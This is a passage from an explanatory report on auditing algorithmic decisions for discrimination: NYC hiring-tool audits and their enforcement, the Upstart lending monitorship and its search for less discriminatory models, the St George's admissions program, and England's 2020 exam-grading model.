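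Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports containing 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software doesn't always score applicants in a way that the law covers, so the gap at most suggests that some required audits are missing.

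In Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings can both be true because each report contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues' sample has about 30 per report, so a 4% failure rate means roughly one low ratio per report on average.

In the larger sample, low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was below four-fifths of the white rate. The rest followed no clear pattern. Some low ratios are probably due to chance, because combining race and sex produces many small groups and the city does not require a significance test.

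More than half of the audits also contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. Using a comparison group with a lower selection rate raises the other groups' ratios. For example, a group with a selection rate of 42% has a ratio of 0.70 if the most selected group, at 60%, is the comparison, but 0.84 if the comparison is a group at 50%.

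Most auditors used records of real applicants, but 16% of the reports relied on test data, which the rules allow when there aren't enough real records. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate, so these audits don't measure how the tool treats real people.

Several employers' audits of HireVue tools, including those of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to contain results from the same underlying analysis. The rules allow this kind of pooling, but it leaves applicants unable to learn how the tool performed at the company that rejected them.

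#### Bounds on the missing data

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 known Black applicants (45%) and 50% of white applicants, so the reported impact ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants have no recorded race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all of them are Black and the tool rejected them, to 63%, if all of them are Black and the tool selected them. With the white rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

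By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The extremes are very unlikely, because the applicants who didn't give their race or sex will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8. Auditors could narrow the range at no extra cost by reporting the selection rate among unidentified applicants. If the tool selected 48 of the 100 unidentified applicants in the example, the rate for Black applicants would be lowest if all 52 of those rejected were Black. That rate would be 36% (90 of 252), and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.71.

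Some auditors and vendors presented audit results as proof of fairness. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer that expects a bad result can avoid publishing an audit by dropping the tool or deciding that the law does not cover it. Published results are therefore likely to look better than the results for all hiring tools would.

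### Enforcement in New York City

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

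Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue audits with repeated results. The department had found the 32 companies through publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had searched for employers with published audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

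The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. That approach was likely to fail, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. Those who did complain might not have reached the right office, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

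The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It also declined to look for violations that nobody had reported, so an employer that publishes a flawed audit may now face more scrutiny than one that publishes none.

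The city has taken a tougher approach since Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list any automated employment tools they use. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that continued for a year could cost an employer more than $500,000.

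In a speech shortly before a City Council hearing in October, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither step changes what an audit must calculate, so an employer that complies fully can still publish a pooled ratio, measured at the median, for a tool that it uses with a much higher cut-off.

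## Lending: credit records and the Upstart audit

Lenders usually learn within a few years whether the people they approved have repaid, so researchers can test scoring methods against real outcomes on a large scale. Outside audits of a lender's own model are much rarer than such tests. The most detailed public example is the audit of Upstart, a US company whose software approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors.

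### Accuracy, price and noise in credit records

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated mortgage market, machine learning also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups.

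Machine learning could have this effect by inferring race from other inputs, or by capturing more complicated relationships between default and inputs such as income. The researchers attributed most of the change to the second cause. Removing proxies for race would therefore have done little to reverse it.

When base rates differ, better predictions can also widen the gap in approvals. Suppose the earlier lender, which approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups A and B, gets a better model that lets it approve 90% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones.

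| | Original model | More accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rates, A and B | 56% and 44% | 58% and 42% |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Approved applicants who repay, A and B | 85.7% and 72.7% | 93.1% and 85.7% |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Miscalibration plus imbalance | 0.032 | 0.018 |

The impact ratio gets worse, but the repayment gap among approved applicants shrinks from 13 percentage points to 7. The total of miscalibration and imbalance, which the accounting identity relates to the model's error, falls by 44%. In group B, 40 more good borrowers and 60 fewer bad borrowers get a loan. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio would miss the benefit to those 40 people.

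Prices can diverge between groups in the same way. Suppose a crude model predicts a 10% chance of default for everyone, so everyone pays the same interest rate. A better model sorts applicants into a 5% class and a 15% class, with 60% of group A but only 40% of group B in the safer class. The average predicted risk is now 9% in group A and 11% in group B, so group B pays more on average, although the 40% of its members in the safer class pay less than before.

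Some price gaps have little to do with default risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared borrowers whose mortgages carried the same credit risk for the lender, which was possible because government-backed institutions bear most of the default risk on many US mortgages. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. For mortgages issued in 2018–2019, the gaps were smaller at online lenders. Better default predictions would not remove such a gap, which a lender can create without using race, for instance by charging more to people who are less likely to compare offers.

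Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half.

Noise in credit data can cause a gap in approvals even when two groups would repay at the same rate, and it harms the group with noisier data mainly when lenders are selective. Suppose half of group C and half of group D would repay. Group C's credit files allow a lender to split the group into two halves with repayment rates of 90% and 10%. Group D's files are thinner, so the lender can only split it into halves with rates of 60% and 40%. A lender that requires at least a 70% chance of repayment approves half of group C and nobody in group D. A lender that accepts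 a 30% chance approves everyone in group D and still only half of group C.

A more sophisticated model can't help group D much if the group's credit records don't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. The lender needs other information, which is why Upstart asked applicants about their education.

### How Upstart came to be audited

Upstart launched its platform in 2014, aiming to approve more people with limited credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with Sentrana, a machine learning company, and a statistician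 from BLDS, which sells fair-lending analysis. Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

The second report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), describes how Upstart decides on loan applications. An applicant must first meet the minimum requirements of at least one partner bank. Upstart's machine learning model then predicts the applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early, which costs the lender interest. A pricing program turns these predictions into an annual interest rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart rejects the applicant.

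Because of this design, the same difference in predicted risk can appear as a gap in approvals or in prices. A bank with a low maximum rate rejects some applicants whom a bank with a higher maximum would approve at a high rate. The monitor based its calculations on a large partner bank with the most permissive limits, so approval gaps may have been wider at stricter banks.

Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of those colleges earn $50,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $60,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above the average for its type, so the model treats it like a college of the other type whose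 graduates earn $66,000. The monitor tested only the model with these changes, so nobody outside Upstart knows how much difference they made.

### The proxy test

The monitor treated an input as a close proxy if it was useful to Upstart's model only or mostly because it correlated with a protected trait. To look for proxies, the monitor trained surrogate models to predict each borrower's race, sex or age group from all of Upstart's inputs. It then compared their predictions with random guesses that matched each group's share of borrowers.

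The monitor measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of people the surrogate assigns to a group who belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members the surrogate correctly assigns to it. The results for race come from the 2021 report, and those for sex and age from the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022).

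| Trait predicted | Random guess | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Upstart's inputs predicted race only slightly better than guessing, and sex by a larger margin. The monitor judged both margins too small to matter but gave no F1 cut-off, so another auditor could reasonably have investigated the result for sex further. The monitor also ranked the inputs by how much each one revealed about race, and none came near its threshold for further review.

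Age was different, as it often is in lending, because many credit inputs measure time, such as how long an account has been open. The monitor therefore trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those aged 62 or over, with and without the inputs most closely tied to age. Removing those inputs made at least one model significantly less accurate. The monitor concluded that they did more than separate older borrowers from younger ones. But among borrowers under 62, an input such as graduation year could still help the model tell a 25-year-old from a 55-year-old, so the test doesn't show that the input is useful for reasons unrelated to age.

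Lenders can weaken an input's link with the applicant's age by capping the input, for instance by counting every account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart already did this and put its policy in writing during the audit. It later accepted the monitor's advice to apply tighter caps to unconventional inputs such as graduation year.

Individual inputs can pass a proxy test even if a combination of them reveals race. Suppose half of each group rents and half has a store card. In group A only the renters have cards, and in group B only the homeowners do. Neither fact alone helps predict an applicant's group, but together they identify it perfectly. A random forest can detect some combinations like this, so its low score in predicting race is somewhat reassuring. But the monitor could not see which combinations Upstart's own model had formed, and it declined to rule out proxies. The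 race labels were also estimated from surnames and addresses, and errors in them could make the inputs look less predictive of race than they were.

### The approval gap and the 0.90 threshold

A model without proxies can still approve one group much less often than another. The monitor used an impact ratio threshold of 0.90 and a test of statistical significance to decide whether a gap in approvals called for a search for alternatives. That threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor argued that a lender can rebuild an automated model and predict the effect of each change quite precisely, whereas an employer often can't tell whether a different hiring test would be valid or reduce the gap. It also reported that many financial institutions use 0.90 in their own checks.

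For interest rates, the monitor used the standardized mean difference:

SMD = (group's average rate − comparison group's average rate) / standard deviation of all rates

It set the threshold at 0.30. If rates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, average rates of 22% and 20% would give an SMD of 0.25, which is too small to prompt a search.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and applicants aged 62 or over had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. In the first quarter of 2022, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate, but again only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. No group's price gap exceeded the threshold. The public reports leave out the exact ratios, so readers can't tell whether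 Upstart would have passed the four-fifths rule.

The monitor did not adjust the ratios for credit scores or other measures of risk. Adjusting for these can help detect unequal treatment by loan officers, but here it would have meant assuming that only the existing measures of risk could work. The unadjusted gap therefore does not show that Upstart broke the law or misjudged Black borrowers. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company's reply that such gaps are an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity. The monitor also said it often finds a gap of this size for at least one group in other lenders' models.

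Upstart separately tests calibration by checking whether its model overestimates default risk for a protected group compared with others. If Black borrowers default exactly as often as the model predicts, the model would pass this check. But the gap in approvals could still be larger than necessary if another model would predict equally well and approve more Black applicants.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

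The monitor looked for such a model by removing different combinations of inputs and retraining. For each combination, it also tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that control how the model learns. It measured each model's accuracy and its effect on every group. Race and sex were never inputs, and the monitor used its estimates of them only to compare the finished models.

The traditional method of removing one input at a time explores far fewer possibilities. A model's 20 inputs can be combined in more than a million ways, only 20 of which leave out exactly one input. Dropping one input may also achieve little if another carries the same information. For instance, if a model uses both ZIP code and the average house price nearby, removing either one leaves most of the information about neighbourhood in place.

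The monitor set six constraints on its choice of an alternative:

1. **Accuracy:** it must not perform meaningfully worse than the baseline, which is the model in use.
2. **Model quality:** it must pass the other checks that a lender would normally apply.
3. **No new gaps:** it must not push another group's impact ratio below 0.90.
4. **No worsening of existing gaps:** if another group's ratio is already below 0.90, it must not fall by a statistically significant amount.
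5. **Equal validity:** it must not predict risk much less accurately for another group.
6. **Choice among several:** if more than one model qualifies, the details of the case decide, such as which model most reduces the total shortfall in approvals.

The third constraint allows small losses for groups that are doing well. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any loss would exclude this model because of the slight drop for women, despite the large gain for Black applicants.

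Two models from the search show the choice Upstart faced. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. The public report does not explain how Upstart calculates the score.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
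| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Expected annual return for investors | 0.45 points lower | 1.27 points lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It predicted default as well as the baseline did, so its lower accuracy seems to have come mainly from predicting early repayment less well. Model 4 missed more of the borrowers who later defaulted, and its error was too large for the monitor to recommend it.

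The profit estimates probably make both alternatives look worse than they are, because they assume that the baseline's predictions are correct. Whenever an alternative approves someone the baseline rates as risky, the calculation counts the expected loss, even if the rating is wrong. In a separate check, all three models overestimated defaults, and Model 4 did so least. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either alternative because more people would have accepted loans. But its partners would have borne the losses, and Upstart needs their money to operate.

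Selective labels also limited the search, because neither the baseline nor the alternatives could learn from rejected applicants who would have repaid. The monitor also never checked whether Model 2 met the fifth constraint. Upstart had replaced the baseline before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future models instead of adopting Model 2. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an auditor who needs a year or more to test a model will often finish after the lender has replaced it.

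### The impasse over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough. To estimate a model's error, Upstart divides its loan records into equal parts, called folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every fold. The error varies between folds because some contain loans that are harder to predict.

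The monitor used this variation to set an uncertainty interval around the baseline's average error. With k folds, an alternative passed if

alternative's average error − baseline's average error ≤ s / √k

where s is the standard deviation of the baseline's error across the folds. The right-hand side is the standard error of the average, which was 10 points for Upstart's model with five folds. In the monitor's reasoning, the baseline had about a 68% chance of an average error within 10 points of the reported figure on similar data. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the baseline, so an alternative within the same range should also serve its needs.

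Upstart compares the two models on the same folds and calculates the difference in error on each one. It then tests whether the average difference, d̄, is distinguishable from zero:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √k)

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Some loans are hard for both models to predict. Taking the difference removes this shared variation, so the test can detect a much smaller loss of accuracy.

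The following invented figures show how an alternative can pass the monitor's test and fail Upstart's.

| Fold | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 472 | 476 | 4 |
| 2 | 486 | 491 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 514 | 519 | 5 |
| 5 | 528 | 534 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The baseline's errors on the five folds have a standard deviation of 22.1, so the standard error is 22.1/√5, or 9.9. The alternative is 5 points worse on average, which is less than 9.9, so it passes the monitor's test. Upstart's test uses the differences between the two models on each fold. These have a standard deviation of only 0.71, so t is 5/(0.71/√5), or about 15.8. The threshold for statistical significance with five folds is 2.78, so the alternative fails.

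#### The case for each test

Upstart's test is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another, because a model that is worse on every fold is very likely to be worse on similar loans in future, however much the folds differ. In Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argues that accuracy matters more to it than to a traditional bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors who watch it closely. Upstart normally replaces a model only if the new one is at least 1 point more accurate, to justify the cost of the update. By that standard, Model 2's loss of 4.8 points is not trivial.

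The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. To test this, it trained a baseline and an alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, after the training period. When the monitor split those later loans into five parts, the alternative did better on two of them. The experiment supports the monitor's view, but not strongly, because it used a simpler model than Upstart's, covered one later quarter, and used data from after the training period to decide which inputs to remove.

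The monitor also relied on the official commentary on Regulation B, under which the test at the time was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. The monitor thought a court might well accept an alternative that was approximately as good, much as some courts have let employers treat close test scores as equal. It conceded that a court could also side with Upstart.

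The monitor worried mainly that if any detectable loss of accuracy is enough to reject an alternative, a lender could carry out elaborate searches and rarely change anything. A lender builds its baseline to do as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so an alternative will usually do slightly worse on that measure. Upstart says its method can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

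The monitor's interval has a weakness: its width depends on the amount of testing as well as on business needs. With 15 folds instead of five, the permitted loss would have been about 5 points instead of 10. Model 2 would have passed either way, but a model with a 7-point loss would have passed only with five folds. Losses could also build up if a lender accepted a slightly less accurate model at each update and used it as the next baseline.

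A lender could combine the strengths of both tests by deciding in advance the largest loss of accuracy it will accept, then using the paired differences to check whether the alternative stays within that limit. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 4.1 to 5.9 points, so the alternative would pass if the limit were 8 points and fail if it were 3. The two sides could still disagree about the limit, but they would be debating money and access to loans rather than the number of folds.

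Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and the proxy tests. It also developed a new search method, adversarial debiasing, which uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and provide feedback to reduce them. But it planned to use this method only when a ratio falls below 0.80 or the model overestimates a group's risk, citing the resources it requires. It normally uses a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method below 0.90 if it works as well as Upstart believes.

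### How many alternatives exist

The duty to search for an alternative makes most sense if there are many models to choose from. Often, several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a company should therefore make a reasonable search itself instead of waiting for a plaintiff to find a better model.

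Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when accuracy must conflict with equal selection rates. They define the usefulness of a lender's decisions as

U = share of good borrowers approved − λ × share of bad borrowers approved

where λ is the weight the lender gives to avoiding bad loans. If group A has the higher base rate, equal approval rates are possible without any loss of usefulness as long as U is no higher than

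U* = 1 − min(n_A / n_good, λ × n_B / n_bad) × (base rate of A − base rate of B)

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and n_good and n_bad are the numbers of good and bad borrowers. In the earlier lending example, all four numbers are 1,000. With λ = 1, U* is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The original lender's U is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A lender who knew who would repay could approve 400 good borrowers from each group and nobody else, giving equal approval rates and a U of 0.8. The earlier, more accurate model, with approval rates of 90% and 10%, is exactly at the limit.

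A lender with an ordinary model therefore can't argue that different base rates make its approval gap mathematically unavoidable. But the proof assumes perfect knowledge of who will repay, so it doesn't show that anyone could build a better model from the lender's records. The example of groups C and D shows why building one may be impossible.

#### Limits of the search

Finding the least discriminatory model is an NP-hard problem, so no known exact method stays fast as the problem grows. Laufer and colleagues proved that a lender with full information could efficiently get as close to that model as it liked. This difficulty therefore does little to excuse a lender from looking for a less discriminatory model, provided the law ignores very small improvements.

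Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) proposed a more exact search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. According to Laufer and colleagues, the method works for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It uses an optimization program to search for alternatives while limiting both false positive and false negative rates. Because it optimizes results on a fixed set of records, an improvement may not carry over to new applicants.

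A plaintiff could exploit that weakness. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and treats all groups equally on the new ones, but it is useless for lending. They argue that a court should ask how a proposed model is likely to perform on future applicants, which requires both measurements and judgement about whether the model is reasonable.

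Hindsight creates a related problem. Suppose a lender chooses between two models that look equally accurate and equally fair. A year later, the applications show that the other model would have approved more Black applicants. This is a good reason to switch models, but the lender had no way to know it when choosing, so it is a poor reason to hold the lender responsible for past decisions.

Laufer and colleagues also tested how well a simple search works. They trained thousands of versions of each type of model by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. From up to 100 versions, they picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, then tested it on another set.

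On US income data, resampling a random forest reduced the gap by about 1 percentage point and slightly improved usefulness. The gap fell by 4.5 points for a decision tree, with no significant loss of usefulness, and by 1.7 points for logistic regression, where usefulness also fell. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

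The search often missed the best version. For random forests on the income data, the chosen version had the smallest gap on the new records in only 30% to 37% of trials. On the German records, it did so in 0.4% to 1.8% of trials, compared with 1% for a random choice among 100 versions. Even a lender that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues suggest that punishing lenders for this may be a mistake.

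Multiplicity also raises a concern about arbitrariness, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses. If two equally accurate models disagree about 100 applicants, those people's loans depend on which model the lender happens to choose. Choosing the model with the smaller group gap at least gives the lender a reason, though it is unlikely to satisfy an applicant whom the other model would have approved.

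### What other lenders do

Upstart's strict position on accuracy is common among lenders. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test their models. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their main method was still to drop one input at a time. A few had built thousands of models and chosen the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Other firms accepted no loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in an accuracy measure meaningful.

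Some interviewees thought lenders were inconsistent because they often let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it as conditions change, yet reject a much smaller loss when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that, in practice, lenders accept an alternative model if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the baseline's, falls within the baseline's confidence interval, or still exceeds that of an earlier version of the lender's system. The confidence-interval test resembles the one the monitor used at Upstart.

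Many lenders also separate the people who build models from the people who test them, to keep race out of the models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out applicants' race indirectly. These rules reduce the risk of disparate treatment, but they make it harder to find a fairer model.

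Lenders may not use even a good alternative, because executives usually decide whether it is worth the cost. One lender often skipped testing models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them. Another compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and treated a match as enough to justify a disparity. That check can reveal miscalibration but not whether an equally accurate model would approve more people from the group.

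Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and the people they did interview may have described their firms' practices too favourably. The interviewees were clear that lenders test because regulators examine them regularly, and they worried more about a bad examination than about a lawsuit. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, the firm "wouldn't even do this review". The legal incentive to test has weakened since the interviews, because the federal credit regulator removed the effects test from Regulation B in 2026.

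## University admission and exam grades: cases and simulations

Universities have had no equivalent of the federal examiners who visit US lenders. The two best-documented cases come from Britain. A lecturer exposed one algorithm, and the other failed publicly within days of a national results day.

### St George's: a program built to copy its selectors

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the initial selection. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how he studied the selectors' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

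The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred race from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls seeing Evans enter an application in November 1986, when Collier was a senior lecturer. The screen had questions about sex and ethnicity. At Collier's request, Evans entered the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, low enough for an interview. Evans then entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. According to Evans, race counted for much more than sex.

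Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the commission found that the school had discriminated. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that the school refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year because of their sex or origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those. If the 60 had been interviewed and had done as well as the other interviewees, about 42 would have received offers each year. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

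Collier's test was a correspondence audit with a single applicant, and it showed that the program treated otherwise identical applicants differently. The program very probably violated equal opportunity too, since good applicants were less likely to get an interview if they were women or had foreign-sounding names. Because minority applicants had to meet a higher standard, those who got an interview may have been as likely as white interviewees to become good doctors, which would satisfy predictive parity, or more likely, which would violate it. Nobody published the records needed to check.

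As with biased manager ratings, an auditor who treated the selectors' past choices as correct would have found little wrong with the program. Its 90–95% correlation with those choices partly measured how closely it reproduced the selectors' discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias. It did make the old bias easier to prove, because Evans could run the same applicant through it twice, which nobody can do with a selection panel.

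The makeup of St George's student body would also have misled an auditor. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* notes that Black and Asian students seemed well represented at St George's. Nobody could calculate selection rates by race from the application forms, so the commission recommended adding a question on racial origin.

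### England's 2020 grades: how the model worked

English students usually take A-level exams at 18, and universities make most offers conditional on the grades, which run from A* down to E. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to submit the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject and the student's rank within the class.

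The teachers were optimistic. Their grades would have given 37.7% of entries an A or A*, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the model that it used to bring the grades back into line. The model first predicted how many of each grade a class should get. In simplified form,

predicted share = school's past share + (share expected for this year's class − share expected for earlier classes)

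The two expected shares come from the national relationship between students' exam results at 16 and their later A-level grades. Suppose 10% of a school's history students in earlier years got an A or A*, and the expected shares are 20% for those students and 24% for this year's class. The prediction for this year is then 10% + (24% − 20%), or 14%, so a class of 50 gets seven grades of A or A*. These go to the seven students the teachers ranked highest, and the student ranked eighth gets a B at best, whatever grade the teachers submitted.

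#### The exemption for small classes

The model could not predict reliably for small classes, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades there. It measured the size of a class with a harmonic mean, which gives more influence to the smaller of two numbers:

size = 1 / (0.5/entries this year + 0.5/past entries)

If the size was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the number of each grade. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two. A class with six entries this year and 12 in the past has a size of 8, so the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 8)/(15 − 5), or 70%. If the teachers put 80% of the class at B or above and the model puts 50% there, the blend gives 71%. A class with a size above 15 and the same two figures would get 50%.

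The exemption for small classes affected some subjects far more than others. In mathematics, 71% of schools had classes large enough to be graded by the model alone, compared with 2% in German and 3% in Latin. Among A-level students whose earlier results were on record, the share who got an A* was 19 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in mathematics.

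Ofqual could have lowered grades in larger classes to offset the generous grades in small ones. It decided not to, because students in larger classes would then have received lower grades than the statistics implied. But this left them at a disadvantage when they competed with students from small classes for the same university places.

#### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual tested the model on exam entries from 2019, for which it already had the real results. The model gave the exact grade for 68% of entries in history, 61% in mathematics, 42% in German and 27% in Italian. These figures are probably too high because they assume that teachers rank their students correctly. Ofqual's headline figure was that 51 of 55 subjects had more than 90% of grades within one grade of the real grade, but this leaves out schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. With those schools included,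 41 of the 55 subjects reach 90%.

Compared with ordinary exams, the model looks better than its raw figures suggest. Examiners also disagree about marks, and Ofqual found that the chance of getting the "definitive" grade in a normal year fell within a similar range. But students whose exams are marked badly have at least sat them, and can ask for a review of the marking.

One of the other models Ofqual tested was slightly more accurate than the one it chose, by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points in each of the eight subjects for which it published a full comparison. Besides accuracy, Ofqual considered how easily the exam boards could run a model and how easily schools could understand it.

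### What Ofqual and its critics measured

The model and the small-class rule together lowered 39% of the grades teachers had assigned, about 280,000, and raised 2%. Critics focused on the differences between types of school, which appear in Ofqual's own figures.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2018 | A or A* in 2019 | Calculated grades, 2020 | Change from 2019, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
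| Independent (fee-paying) | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

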